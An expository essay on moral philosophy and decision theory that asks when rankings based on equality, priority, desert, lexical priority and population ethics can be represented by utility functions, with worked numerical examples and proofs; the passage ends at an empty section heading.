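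Egalitarians could restrict their view to people who are connected in some way. Parfit thinks this restricted view is coherent but implausible, because inequality would then be bad in itself only where it also tends to have bad effects, which would be a strange coincidence. If egalitarians restrict their view to a single community, he suspects that they really object to injustice. He calls such people "deontic" egalitarians. They think we should sometimes aim for equality, but not because inequality makes outcomes worse, so their view may not affect the betterness ordering.

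Another option is to accept that the dead matter. If two people's claims depend on how they compare with others, assuming that we can leave the others out begs the question. The implication is also less strange if the third person is a neighbour. It seems reasonable to ask how the rest of a village is doing before deciding how much inequality between two of its members is acceptable.

Broome defends separability in a way that leaves room for fairness. In *Weighing Goods* (1991) he argued for an "interpersonal addition theorem". As a review of his later book *Weighing Lives* explains, the theorem ranks distributions of wellbeing within a single group of people by the total of their good. Broome's main argument for it concerns uncertain outcomes, but he also answers the objection from equality. If inequality is unfair, he argues, it is unfair to someone, and that unfairness is bad for that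 person. We should therefore count it when we assess how good their life is.

We can do this in the worked example. Count each person's welfare twice, and subtract half of the gap between that person and everyone who is better off:

| Welfare | First person's good | Second person's good | Third person's good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 0 | 16 | 16 | −8 | 24 |
| 4, 15, 0 | 2.5 | 30 | −9.5 | 23 |
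| 8, 8, 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 4, 15, 20 | −5.5 | 27.5 | 40 | 62 |

The totals are the same as before, but each is now a sum of one term per person. The reversal no longer violates separability, because the condition of the first two people depends on whether the third has 20 units or 0. For example, having 8 units is worth 16 if nobody has more, but only 10 if someone has 20.

This resembles adding desert to virtue and happiness to make the Kantian ordering additive, and it raises the same question of whether the new factor is genuine. If it is, a person's life would be worse because of people across the Atlantic whom nobody on their own side has heard of. It is easier to believe that unfairness within a family or workplace makes a life worse than that unfairness between continents that have had no contact does.

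Separability can also fail for reasons unrelated to equality. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average welfare. This gives the same ranking as total welfare when the population is fixed, so it is separable in that case, but not when the population can change. Adding a person at 5 raises the average from 3 to 4 if the only other person is at 3, and lowers it from 10 to 7.5 if the other person is at 10. On this view, whether it is better for someone to exist depends on how well off everyone else is, including the dead. Parfit objected that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children.

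In *Separability of Lives*, Broome distinguishes separability of lives, which applies to a fixed population, from the stronger separability of people, which also covers cases where someone never exists. Average utilitarianism satisfies only the first, but a utility function can still represent it, namely average welfare.

### Levelling down

Suppose a disaster makes the better-off as badly off as everyone else and helps nobody. If inequality is bad in itself, the disaster has still made things better in one way. Parfit calls this the Levelling Down Objection. In one of his examples, we blind the sighted without helping the blind.

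Parfit grants that egalitarians, who also value welfare, think the disaster makes things worse overall. But he thinks the problem is their claim that anything about it is good. Prioritarians avoid this claim, since a loss to someone well off only lowers that person's term in the sum. Deontic egalitarians avoid it too, because they can say we have a reason to remove inequality only if doing so helps the worse off.

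The objection concerns the explanation of the ranking more than the ranking itself. If an outcome with welfare levels of 8, 8 and 20 is levelled down to 8, 8 and 8, its value falls from 60 to 48. In the formula with gaps, the value goes from 72 − 12 to 48 − 0, so losing welfare lowers it by 24 and ending the inequality raises it by 12. We can also write the same function as total welfare plus, for each pair of people, the welfare of the worse-off person. Then the value goes from 36 + 24 to 24 + 24, and neither term increases. Someone who accepts the ranking can therefore reject the claim that levelling down is good in one way, but only by giving up the idea that the gaps themselves are bad.

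Larry Temkin, who wrote *Inequality* (1993), defends that idea. He argues that the objection gets its force from the general principle that one outcome cannot be better than another in any respect unless it is better for someone in some respect. Temkin rejects this principle. He thinks there is something bad about the most evil people faring better than saints, even if changing this would benefit nobody. If so, fairness between people could also matter without being good for anyone.

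A prioritarian can accept the example about sinners and still deny that equality is a value of the same kind. But someone who rejects equality only because levelling down helps nobody cannot give this reply, since taking undeserved happiness from a sinner may help nobody either.

### What people deserve

Desert comes in two forms. Non-comparative desert concerns whether each person gets what they deserve, regardless of what others have or deserve, while comparative desert concerns how people stand relative to one another.

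In *The Geometry of Desert*, Kagan (2005) builds a theory of the first kind from a case about painkillers. An explosion in a factory has injured Amos and Boris, and there is only one dose of painkiller. If Boris caused the explosion by his negligence, most of us think it is better to give the dose to Amos. We could represent this by multiplying each person's gains by a number that falls as their guilt rises. If Tom's multiplier is 0.6 and Larry's is 0.8, giving Tom 15 units is worth 9 and giving Larry 10 units is worth 8, so it is better to help Tom even though he is more to blame.

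Retributivists think that some people deserve to suffer, which would require a negative multiplier. But if Dorian's multiplier is −0.3, the more he suffers the better, without limit. Kagan thinks even retributivists should reject this. On his view, each person deserves a certain level of welfare, and value falls as the person moves away from it in either direction. On a graph with welfare along the bottom, value forms a mountain whose peak is further to the right for more virtuous people.

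Feldman proposed adjusting the value of each pleasure and pain for how far the person deserves it. Arrhenius, in *Desert as Fit*, finds two different ideas in this proposal. On the merit idea, pleasure is worth more the more someone deserves. On the fit idea, its value depends on how closely it matches what the person deserves. Feldman values a life at 2 if the person deserves one unit of pleasure and gets it, but at −49 if the person deserves 100 units and gets one. The merit idea would instead make the second life better.

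Arrhenius develops the fit idea. The value of a life is the pleasure in it plus a term for the fit, which falls as the pleasure p moves away from the deserved level d, and falls faster the further away it gets. The value of an outcome is the sum over lives. A simple formula of this kind is

p − (p − d)².

If someone deserves 10, raising their pleasure from 5 to 10 raises the value from −20 to 10. If they deserve 0, the same change lowers the value from −20 to −90. The ordering is therefore not separable in desert and pleasure, because multiplying out the square produces the term 2pd. But it is separable across people if we treat each person's desert and pleasure together as one factor.

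On such a view, equal shares can be best even though equality has no value in itself. Suppose two people each deserve 10 units of pleasure and there are 14 to share. If they get 7 each, the value is 14 − 9 − 9 = −4. If one gets 10 and the other 4, it is 14 − 0 − 36 = −22. Arrhenius proves that, on any version of his theory, equal shares are the best way to divide a fixed amount of pleasure among equally deserving people. *Explaining the Geometry of Desert* reports that Kagan has used a similar claim about fit to argue that equality has no intrinsic value.

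The simple formula is probably too simple, because it values an extra unit equally for someone who has 1 and deserves 2 and for someone who has 99 and deserves 100. Arrhenius thinks the first person should have priority, because that person has only half of what they deserve. Dividing the penalty by d fixes this for people who deserve some pleasure, since the extra unit then adds 1.5 to the first person's total and 1.01 to the second's.

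Kagan adds that if either a saint or a sinner must get 10 units less than they deserve, it seems better to shortchange the sinner. If one of them must get 10 units too much, it seems better to give the extra to the saint. So the saint's mountain should be steeper than the sinner's on the left, where people get less than they deserve, and gentler on the right, where they get more, which means the mountains tilt like a swinging bell as we move from vice to virtue.

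Thomas Hurka objects to this "bell motion" in *The Geometry of Desert, by Shelly Kagan* (2014), his review of the book that grew out of the lecture. Bell motion implies that, for a very vicious person, too much punishment is hardly bad at all and too little is much worse. Many people think it is a greater injustice to punish even a bad person too much than too little. The two sides would draw the curves differently, but either can still add up one curve per person.

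### Desert relative to other people

Parfit notes that if we treated everyone equally unjustly, there would be no comparative injustice. On the traditional account of comparative desert, which goes back to Aristotle, people's shares should be proportional to their merit, so if Ann is twice as virtuous as Bob, she should be twice as happy.

As Hurka explains, Kagan has several objections to proportionality. If Bob is unavoidably suffering 10 units of pain, proportionality seems to require Ann, who is twice as virtuous, to suffer 20. If Ann instead has zero virtue and zero happiness, any amount of happiness for Bob seems to be in proportion. Kagan proposes that we compare losses instead, measuring how far each person falls below his or her own peak in value. If Ann has less than she deserves and this makes things 5 units worse, comparative desert requires Bob to have less than he deserves too,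 by an amount that also makes things 5 units worse.

Let a and b be Ann's and Bob's losses when neither has too much. A view that cares about both kinds of desert might then use the formula

−(a + b) − 2|a − b|.

If Ann's loss is 5, the value is −15 if Bob gets exactly what he deserves and −10 if his loss is also 5. If Ann's loss is 0, the value is 0 if Bob gets what he deserves and −15 if his loss is 5. So whether Bob should get what he deserves depends on Ann's loss, and the ordering is not separable across people even if we treat each person's desert and welfare as one factor. The ordering also implies that levelling down can make things better overall, as it does when Ann's loss is 5. With ½ in place of 2, it would always be better if Bob got what he deserved, but this would add less to the total value if Ann had a loss.

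Hurka defends a revised form of proportionality. It could say that the division in which Ann suffers twice as much as Bob is the worst rather than the best, and it could decline to compare the virtuous with the vicious. He doubts that we need to proportion Nelson Mandela's happiness to Idi Amin's suffering. He also thinks that Kagan's proposal can favour the virtuous too much. Suppose Bob is five times as virtuous as Ann and deserves five times as much happiness, and Ann gets half of what she deserves. If Bob loses the same amount as Ann, he still gets 90% of what he deserves, which is nine times as much happiness as Ann has.

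### Recent formulas from axioms

Economists usually derive such formulas by first stating conditions on the ranking and then proving which functions satisfy them. Two papers from 2026 do this for moral concerns that total welfare leaves out.

Wienand, Magdalou and colleagues (2026), in *Opportunity-Sensitive Social Welfare*, consider inequality of opportunity. They sort people into types by circumstances beyond their control, such as their parents' income. If q(s) is the share of the population in type s and U(s) is the average logarithm of income in that type, welfare is

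−(1/θ) log Σ q(s)e^(−θU(s)),

where a higher θ means more aversion to unequal opportunities. In one of their examples, 20% of people have rich parents and a 90% chance of earning $2 rather than $1, while everyone else has a 40% chance. Half the population earns each amount. If everyone had an even chance, welfare would be 0.347 whatever the value of θ. With the unequal chances, it is 0.338 if θ is 1 and 0.313 if θ is 5, although the overall distribution of income is the same.

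The ranking is additive across types, even though its formula is the logarithm of a sum. One of the axioms says that types with the same income distribution in both societies do not affect the comparison, so the ranking is separable across types. For fixed population shares, the sum of −q(s)e^(−θU(s)) gives the same order as the logarithm. The ranking is not separable across individuals, however. If Amy and Ben belong to different types and only one of them can earn $2, it is better if the one from the poorer type does, and which type is poorer depends on what other people earn.

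For the United States, the formula gives few rankings of birth cohorts or regions that hold for every plausible θ. Income mobility between generations was substantially lower for people born in the 1960s than for those born in the 1950s, but with a low θ, the formula does not show a corresponding fall in welfare.

Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, start from medical triage. Hospitals normally treat the sickest first, but under many crisis guidelines they try to save as many lives as possible. Switching from the crisis rule to the normal one when welfare passes some threshold, though natural, can leave no consistent choice. Suppose one patient has a 10% chance of survival and another has a 50% chance, and a single ventilator would double either chance. The crisis rule maximizes the average chance, so it gives the ventilator to the stronger patient,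 for an average of 0.55. The normal rule maximizes the lowest chance, so it gives the ventilator to the weaker patient, for a minimum of 0.2. If the threshold is 0.4, the crisis rule leads to welfare above it and the normal rule leads to welfare below it, so each rule produces a result to which the other rule should apply.

Their solution is to let the weight on the worst off rise smoothly with welfare, and to require the level of welfare that sets the weight to be the level that results. In the simplest version, where all welfare levels lie between 0 and 1, the value v satisfies

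v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum,

so v = average / (1 + average − minimum). Take 100 patients with the same two survival chances, and 50 ventilators:

| Weak patients | Who gets ventilators first | Average | Minimum | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | The weak | 0.67 | 0.2 | **0.456** |
| 10 | The strong | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.441 |
| 30 | The weak | 0.51 | 0.2 | 0.389 |
| 30 | The strong | 0.63 | 0.1 | **0.412** |

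It is better to treat the weak patients first when there are 10 of them, but the strong patients first when there are 30. A single utility function implies both rankings, and it is not separable across people. If a third person is at 0.1, it is better for two others to have 0.2 and 0.6 than 0.3 each, because the minimum is the same and the average is higher. If the third person is at 0.9, it is better for the two others to have 0.3 each, because this raises the minimum from 0.2 to 0.3.

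Echenique and colleagues prove that a function of this general type can represent a complete and transitive ranking exactly when the ranking satisfies five conditions. Three are standard or nearly so. The ranking must be continuous, it must count a gain for everyone as an improvement, and it must be convex, meaning that if two outcomes are each better than an equal one, so is any weighted average of them, taken person by person. The fourth condition is that if an unequal outcome is exactly as good as an equal one, any weighted average of the two is just as good. The fifth is that if an unequal outcome is better than an equal one, it remains better when everyone's welfare shrinks in the same proportion. One could reject the fifth condition on moral grounds, by holding that equality matters more when everyone is worse off.

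They also study views of that opposite kind, including one that ranks outcomes by the level of the worst-off person until everyone is above some threshold, and by the average after that. Suppose the threshold is 10. Two people at 10 and 20 then have a value of 10, while two people at 10.1 and 19.9 have a value of 15. This ranking has a utility function even though the ranking is not continuous, since an arbitrarily small change can make an outcome much better than others it was previously worse than.

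## Which complete moral rankings have no utility function?

The formulas for priority, equality and desert are all utility functions, even when the rankings they represent are not separable or not continuous. But some complete and transitive rankings have no utility function. These rankings must cover uncountably many outcomes, because every complete and transitive ranking of countably many outcomes has a utility function. Some rankings of uncountably many outcomes also have one. For example, if welfare can take any value from 0 to 1 and more is always better, the level of welfare is a utility function.

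### The order-density condition

Debreu found the exact condition in 1954. Gorno and Monteiro (2026), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, restate it while generalizing it to incomplete rankings. A complete and transitive ordering has a utility function if and only if there is a countable set Z of outcomes such that, whenever x is better than y, some z in Z satisfies

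x is at least as good as z, and z is at least as good as y.

This is the order-density condition. The outcome z may be x or y itself. For levels of welfare from 0 to 1, Z can be the set of fractions, because a fraction lies between any two different numbers and a list can include every fraction.

The condition is sufficient because we can use Z to construct a utility function. We list the members of Z and give the nth a weight of 1/2ⁿ. An outcome's score is the total weight of the members it is at least as good as, plus the total weight of the members it is better than. If x is better than y, every weight in y's score appears in x's score at least as many times, and some z in Z lies between x and y. If x is better than z, then z's weight appears twice in x's score and at most once in y's. If x is exactly as good as z, then z is better than y, so z's weight appears once in x's score and not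 at all in y's. Either way, x scores higher.

The condition is also necessary. Given a utility function, take every pair of fractions and put into Z one outcome whose utility lies between them, if there is one. The only strictly ranked pairs this can miss are those with no outcome between them, such as neighbours in a finite ranking. Each such pair has a gap between its utilities, so we also add one outcome from each side of every gap. The gaps don't overlap and each contains a fraction, so there are only countably many, and Z remains countable.

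### Absolute priority over a continuum

A view gives one value lexical priority over another if the first decides every comparison between options that differ in it, and the second only breaks ties. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that "no amount of pleasure is equal to any amount of virtue" (quoted in Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, *Value Superiority*, 2015). Suppose virtue and pleasure can each come in any amount from 0 to 1, and the slightest gain in virtue outweighs any gain in pleasure.

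Giving virtue a very large weight, as the cinema formula did for rows, does not reproduce this ranking. If virtue counts 1,000 times as much as pleasure, virtue of 0.5001 with no pleasure gets 500.1, and virtue of 0.5 with pleasure of 1 gets 501, although the first should rank higher. Any other weight fails in the same way when the difference in virtue is small enough.

More complicated formulas fail too. Let (v, p) be an outcome with virtue v and pleasure p, and suppose some utility function u represents the ranking.

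1. For every level v, the outcome (v, 1) is better than (v, 0). So there is an open interval of numbers between u(v, 0) and u(v, 1).
2. If v′ is higher than v, then (v′, 0) is better than (v, 1). So the interval for v′ lies entirely above the interval for v, and no two intervals overlap.
3. Every interval contains a fraction, and no fraction lies in two of them. So we can match each level of virtue with a fraction of its own.
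4. There are only countably many fractions, but uncountably many levels of virtue from 0 to 1. This is a contradiction, so u does not exist.

The ranking violates the order-density condition for the same reason. Only outcomes with virtue v lie between (v, 1) and (v, 0), so Z would have to contain an outcome for every level of virtue.

The proof also works for leximin, which ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person, then breaks ties by the welfare of the next worst off, and so on. Maximin, a simpler rule, uses only the welfare of the worst-off person, and that welfare level is its utility function. Maximin therefore ranks (1, 5) and (1, 100) equally. Leximin ranks (1, 100) higher, and because it breaks such ties, no utility function can represent it.

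Suppose each of two people can have any welfare level from 0 to 2. For each number t from 0 to 1, leximin ranks (t, 2) above (t, 1), so a utility function would have to leave an interval between the utilities of these two outcomes. If t′ is higher than t, leximin ranks (t′, 1) above (t, 2), because the worst-off person has t′ instead of t. The intervals therefore do not overlap, and there are again too many of them to fit on the number line. The same argument works for a larger population if we fix everyone else's welfare at 2.

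### When absolute priority fits into numbers

The failure is narrower than it may seem. Suppose a moral view gives absolute priority to avoiding rights violations and uses welfare only to break ties. If violations come in whole numbers k and welfare w is never negative, then

−k + w/(1 + w)

is a utility function for the view. The fraction w/(1 + w) rises with welfare but never reaches 1, so it can never make up for one more violation:

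| Violations | Welfare 0 | Welfare 9 | Welfare 999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| 1 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.001 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.1 | −1.001 |

If welfare can be negative, −2k + w/(1 + |w|) works instead. Both formulas add a term for violations to a term for welfare, and neither assigns an infinite value to anything. So someone who thinks that no benefit can justify a violation doesn't have to say that violations are infinitely bad.

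But suppose violations vary continuously in seriousness, as when someone breaks a promise by arriving late and could be late by any length of time. If avoiding any increase in seriousness, however small, takes priority over welfare, the interval proof applies again and the view has no utility function.

Shi, Wang and Zhang (2020), in *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences*, give the exact condition for any finite or infinite list of values in order of priority, each of which has a utility function on its own. The whole ranking has a utility function if and only if no value except possibly the last has uncountably many levels. Levels that the view treats as equally good count as one, so a view that rounds virtue to the nearest tenth has only finitely many levels of virtue.

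The condition allows the first value's level to be any fraction. Whole numbers are a fixed distance apart, which leaves room between them for the second value, but there are more fractions between any two fractions. Shi and colleagues make room by listing the fractions and giving each one a gap, with the gaps shrinking fast enough that their total length is finite. For example, the nth fraction could get a gap of length 1/2ⁿ. They arrange the gaps in order of the fractions' size, so the gap for ⅓ comes before the gap for ½, and compress the whole range of the second value into each gap.

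The order of priority matters. If the first value can be any real number and the second can only be a rational number, each level of the first needs its own interval, and the construction fails.

A ranking with infinitely many absolute priorities can still have a utility function. Suppose we judge outcomes by an endless list of yes-or-no tests, where each test takes absolute priority over all later ones. We can give an outcome 1/3 for passing the first test, 1/9 for the second, 1/27 for the third, and so on. The values of all the tests after any given one add up to only half the value of that test, so the totals rank outcomes in the right order.

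Mandler's *The lexicographic method in preference theory* (2020) shows that every ordering with a utility function can come from a list of this kind. The list has one test for each fraction r, which an outcome passes if its utility is at least r. If x is better than y, some fraction separates their utilities, so x passes at least one test that y fails, and y passes no test that x fails. Even total utilitarianism is therefore equivalent to an infinite list of absolute priorities. Priority rules out a utility function only when one value has too many levels for each to have its own range of utilities for differences in another value.

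Leximin also has a utility function if welfare comes in whole numbers and the population is fixed. For two people with welfare w₁ and w₂, one such function is −(1/3)^w₁ − (1/3)^w₂. It gives about −0.67 to (1, 1) and about −1 to (0, 100). One person at a given level lowers the total more than two people at the next level up do, so the welfare of the worst off always takes priority. For n people, 1/(n + 1) replaces 1/3.

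### Higher pleasures

John Stuart Mill is often associated with absolute priority. He argued that some pleasures are better in quality than others, and that experienced judges would not give up the better kind for any quantity of the other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish strong from weak superiority. One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of the first is better than any amount of the second, and weakly superior if some amount of the first is better than any amount of the second.

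Derek Parfit made a claim of weak superiority about single lives. He thought a century of ecstasy would be a better life than an eternity whose only pleasures were muzak and potatoes, even though each day of that eternity would be worth living.

Superiority is a weaker claim than lexical priority. Let H be the amount of higher pleasure in a life and L the amount of lower pleasure, both continuous, and consider the formula

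H + L/(1 + L).

One unit of higher pleasure is worth 1, and no amount of lower pleasure alone is worth that much. But lower pleasure can make up for a smaller loss of higher pleasure. A life with 0.9 units of higher pleasure and 1 of lower pleasure is worth 1.4, so it is better than a life with 1 unit of higher pleasure alone. Mill's judges would refuse to exchange their unit of higher pleasure for any quantity of lower pleasure, yet the view has a utility function. It would lack one only if every difference in higher pleasure, however small, took priority over lower pleasure.

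Jonathan Riley, who interprets Mill differently, holds that there are only two options. Either some finite amount of lower pleasure equals a unit of higher pleasure, or the higher pleasure is infinitely better. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this follows only if the values of single units add up. Their counterexample has three kinds of good, worth 5, 3 and 2, where each further item of the same kind adds half as much as the one before:

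| Kind of good | One item | Two items | Three items | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| Second | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One item of the first kind is better than any number of the third, because their combined value never reaches 4. But three items of the second kind are better than one of the first, and three of the third are better than one of the second. So the first kind is strongly superior to the third, even though every value is finite and no kind is strongly superior to the next.

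Weak superiority does appear between neighbours here, since two items of the first kind are worth more than any number of the second. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that this is unavoidable on any complete and transitive ranking. If the first good in a finite sequence is weakly superior to the last, some good in the sequence is weakly superior to the next one. They also prove that the two kinds of superiority coincide if replacing a part of any whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse, and replacing it with something worse always does. The shrinking contributions in the table violate this condition, which is a form of separability.

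Carlson is therefore right that goods of this kind, which he sees as a greater threat to additivity than organic unities are, can prevent us from adding up the values of single items. Whether they also rule out a utility function depends on how finely they vary.

### Lexical views about populations

Total utilitarianism implies that, for any population of people with wonderful lives, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Lexical views avoid it while keeping separability across people. Calvin Baker says these views are popular partly for this reason and partly because they satisfy the conditions in Arrhenius's main impossibility theorem about populations. But Baker objects that they conflict with our intuitions about how good and bad lives outweigh each other.

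Thornley's *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views in Population Axiology* gives a simple lexical ranking. Each life has a whole number of higher goods, such as autonomy and meaning, and a whole number of lower goods, such as sensual pleasure. We rank populations by their total higher goods H, and break ties by their total lower goods L. If wonderful lives contain some higher goods and lives barely worth living contain none, then no number of lives barely worth living is better than one wonderful life.

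This view has a utility function, 2H + L/(1 + |L|), but no sum of one real number per person can represent it, even for a fixed population. Giving one lower good to Ann is as good as giving one to Bob, however many Bob already has. Each further lower good for Bob would therefore have to add the same amount to the sum, and enough of them would outweigh a higher good, which the view rules out. The view is separable, but it is not additive because it violates the Archimedean condition.

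Rusonik, Samuelson and Gilboa (2026), in *Lexitarian Population Ethics*, derive a more general lexical utilitarianism from axioms. They describe a population by how many people occupy each "position", such as a level of nourishment or of self-fulfilment. Two positions are comparable if enough people in either one would be at least as good as one person in the other. Their four axioms are:

- The ranking of populations is complete and transitive.
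- Adding the same people to two populations never changes how they compare, which is a form of separability.
- Any population is at least as good as no one existing.
- If K is better than L, then enough copies of that improvement outweigh any other difference, provided that all the positions involved are comparable.

They prove that a ranking satisfies these axioms exactly when we can sort the positions into classes, from more to less basic, and give each position a number so that the most basic class whose totals differ always decides the ranking. This view can allow medicine for some people to justify less food for others without ever allowing art classes to do so. It therefore avoids an extreme implication of leximin, under which no amount of food for millions of others could justify cutting the poorest person's daily rice from 400 grams to 390. Rusonik and colleagues recover leximin with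 an infinite hierarchy of criteria, one for each level of welfare a person might reach.

Whether lexical utilitarianism has a utility function depends on the positions. If there are countably many positions, a list can include every finite population, so a utility function exists. If nourishment varies continuously and art classes only break ties, there is none. A planner could also first compare the number of people who have enough, and consider their welfare only when that number is the same. Because that number is always whole, the method for rights violations also works here if a single utility function represents all the later considerations.

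### One second of pain

Thornley's objection to lexical views applies whether or not they have a utility function. A series of slight changes, such as adding one second of pain, can turn a wonderful life into one barely worth living. If, at every step, any number of the earlier lives is worse than some larger number of the later ones, then by transitivity any number of wonderful lives is worse than some number of lives barely worth living. This is the Repugnant Conclusion.

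To avoid it, a lexical view must include a step at which some number of lives is not worse than the next ones, however many of those there are. By separability, if one life were worse than a million of the next, two would be worse than two million, and so on, so every number of the earlier lives would be worse than some number of the next. So even a single life must not be worse than lives that differ from it by perhaps a second of pain, however many there are. If the ranking is complete, the single life is better than any number of them.

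Defenders can reply that the extra second makes a large difference in value, because it marks the point where the life stops being autonomous or meaningful. Thornley answers that this only hides the problem, since the two lives are still almost identical in every other respect. Letting higher goods vary continuously would not help either, because a finite sequence must still contain a last life with some higher goods. The view would also no longer have a utility function.

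The other option is to deny that the ranking is complete. The single life would then be neither better nor worse than a large number of the next lives, nor equally good. Thornley thinks this incompleteness is unusually radical, because no number of the next lives would be better than the single life. By contrast, if one job requires a minute more work per week than another, a large enough raise will make the job with more work the better one.

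Thornley then argues that views without lexical priority face a parallel dilemma. He takes a turbulent life whose highs just outweigh its lows and adds one second of pain at a time until the life is bad. If the ranking is complete, the sequence has a last good life, and one such life is better than any number of lives at the next step. He concludes that the dilemma gives us little reason to abandon lexical views for views like total utilitarianism.

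The two cases differ in one way that favours total utilitarianism. On that view, no number of the next lives is enough because adding more of them doesn't make the world better. On the lexical view, each of the next lives does make the world better, yet even a billion of them cannot match one life that is nearly the same.

### Vectors and infinitesimals

The interval proof shows that there are too few real numbers in the right order. One remedy is to give each outcome several numbers and compare them in order. A vector such as (virtue, pleasure) represents lexical priority if we compare the second entries only when the first are equal. For leximin with n people, the vector lists their welfare levels from lowest to highest. According to Mandler, the economist John Chipman showed in 1960 that every complete and transitive ranking has a representation of this kind, although some rankings need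 an infinitely long list of utility functions.

Another remedy is to use more numbers. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, represents lexical priority by

u(r, s) = r + εs,

where r is the level of the first value, s is the level of the second, and ε is a positive infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than ½, ⅓, ¼ and every other positive real number. If two outcomes differ in r, that difference is a real number, so it is larger than anything the second term can contribute. If they have the same r, the one with the higher s gets the higher total.

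Such an ε can exist without contradiction. Rizza starts with all the true statements about real numbers in a suitable formal language and adds, for every real number r, the claim that a new number c is greater than r. Any finite selection of these claims is true of the real numbers if c is large enough. By the compactness theorem of logic, there is a number system in which all the statements and claims are true, and in that system ε is 1/c. The usual rules of arithmetic still hold. For a third value t with the lowest priority, we can add ε²t.

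These numbers work better than infinite values. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that if a superior good were worth ∞, it would be hard to say why two of them are better than one. With infinitesimals, one superior good can be worth 1 and two can be worth 2, while each inferior good is worth ε.

Rizza cites a proof by Skala that every complete and transitive ranking has a utility function in some extension of the real numbers. So lexical priority and leximin lack a utility function only if its values must be real numbers. Using an extension doesn't require any change in the moral view, although how lexical priority should apply to gambles is a separate question.

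### Separability and utility functions are independent

The Kantian ordering is not separable and has a utility function, while lexical priority over virtue and pleasure is separable and has none. All four combinations are possible, even if we consider only how welfare is distributed. The table is for three people whose welfare can be any number from zero up:

| | Has a utility function | Has no utility function |
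|---|---|---|
| Separable across people | Total utilitarianism | Leximin |
| Not separable across people | Rank-weighted equality | Rank-weighted equality first, then the welfare of the worst off |

Leximin compares two outcomes at the lowest welfare level where they have different numbers of people, and prefers the outcome with fewer people at that level. A person unaffected by the choice adds one to the count at the same level in both outcomes. This leaves the comparison unchanged, so leximin is separable. The sum theorem does not apply to leximin because leximin is not continuous.

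Rank-weighted equality gives weights of 3, 2 and 1 from the worst off to the best off. It is not separable, because changing the third person's welfare can reverse its ranking of two ways to divide welfare between the other two people. The view in the last cell ranks by the same scores first, so it has the same reversal.

This ranking also has no utility function. The distributions (2, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 12) both score 12, and the tie-breaker favours the first. In general, for every score s above zero, giving each person s/6 ties with giving s to one person and nothing to the others, and the tie-breaker favours the equal distribution. A utility function would need a separate interval of real numbers for each s, but there are uncountably many values of s and only countably many intervals can fit on the real line without overlapping.

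So we cannot infer whether a moral view has a utility function from whether the value of one person's welfare depends on other people's welfare.

### Infinitely many generations

A ranking can also lack a utility function without any explicit priority rule. Suppose there will be infinitely many generations, and describe each outcome by an endless sequence of welfare levels, one per generation. Two principles seem hard to reject:

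- **Pareto:** if no generation is worse off and at least one is better off, the outcome is better.
- **Impartiality:** if two generations exchange their levels of welfare, the outcome is equally good.

With finitely many generations, total welfare satisfies both Pareto and impartiality. With infinitely many, the total may be infinite. Economists usually avoid this by discounting, which gives later generations less weight. If welfare has an upper and a lower limit, the discounted sum is finite and satisfies Pareto, but it is not impartial. Nakamura (2026) notes in *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* that at a discount rate of 1% per period, welfare 100 periods from now counts for about 37% of its actual value.

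Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that some complete and transitive rankings satisfy both principles. The two principles alone rank some pairs of sequences, and those verdicts are consistent. A theorem by Edward Szpilrajn implies that we can extend any such partial ranking to a complete and transitive one without reversing a strict verdict. The theorem guarantees that the extension exists but gives no procedure for comparing two particular sequences.

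In 2003 Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that no real-valued function satisfies both principles. The proof works even if every generation has welfare 0 or 1. The fractions between 0 and 1 can be listed in a sequence, so the first can be matched with the first generation, the second with the second, and so on. For each real number r between 0 and 1, let A(r) be the outcome in which a generation has 1 if its fraction is below r, and 0 otherwise. Let B(r) be the same outcome, except that the earliest generation with 0 in A(r) has 1 instead. Suppose a function W satisfies both principles.

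1. By Pareto, B(r) is better than A(r), so there is an interval between W(A(r)) and W(B(r)).
2. Take any s higher than r. Everyone who has 1 in A(r) also has 1 in A(s), and so do infinitely many other generations, those whose fractions lie between r and s.
3. B(r) has only one more well-off generation than A(r). By impartiality, we can give its extra unit to one of the generations between r and s without changing the value of the outcome. Now everyone who has 1 also has 1 in A(s), and A(s) has infinitely many more people at 1. By Pareto, A(s) is better than B(r).
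4. So the interval for s lies entirely above the interval for r. Every real number between 0 and 1 needs its own interval, which is impossible.

Gorno and Monteiro describe this as a failure "of representation rather than of ranking". Svensson's rankings compare every pair of sequences, never go in a circle, and satisfy both principles. They violate only the order-density condition. So the theorem shows that an impartial and Paretian view cannot represent its ranking of possible futures with real numbers. It does not show that impartiality between generations is incoherent, or that we must discount the future to have a consistent view.

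Anyone who wants to rank infinite utility streams by a number must weaken Pareto or impartiality, and a small change may not be enough. In *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009) replace Pareto with a condition that, roughly, need not count an improvement if it benefits only finitely many generations. They show that still no real-valued function satisfies both this condition and impartiality.

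Nakamura weakens Pareto further, requiring an outcome to be better only when every generation gains at least some fixed amount. We can then rank futures by their long-run average welfare, the limit of the average over the first T generations as T grows. This average is impartial and gives a real number, but it ignores any change that affects only finitely many generations. If the first million generations went from misery to happiness, the long-run average would stay the same.

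Some futures also have no long-run average. Suppose the first generation has a welfare of 1, the next two have 0, the next four have 1, and the next eight have 0, with each run twice as long as the one before. The average keeps swinging between about ⅓ and ⅔. Nakamura shows how to extend the ranking to such cases, but his axioms do not always determine a single value.

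## What if some outcomes cannot be ranked, or are ranked in a circle?

Lexical priority rules out a utility function only when there are uncountably many outcomes, but three outcomes are enough if a moral view leaves some of them unranked or ranks them in a circle.

### The small-improvement argument

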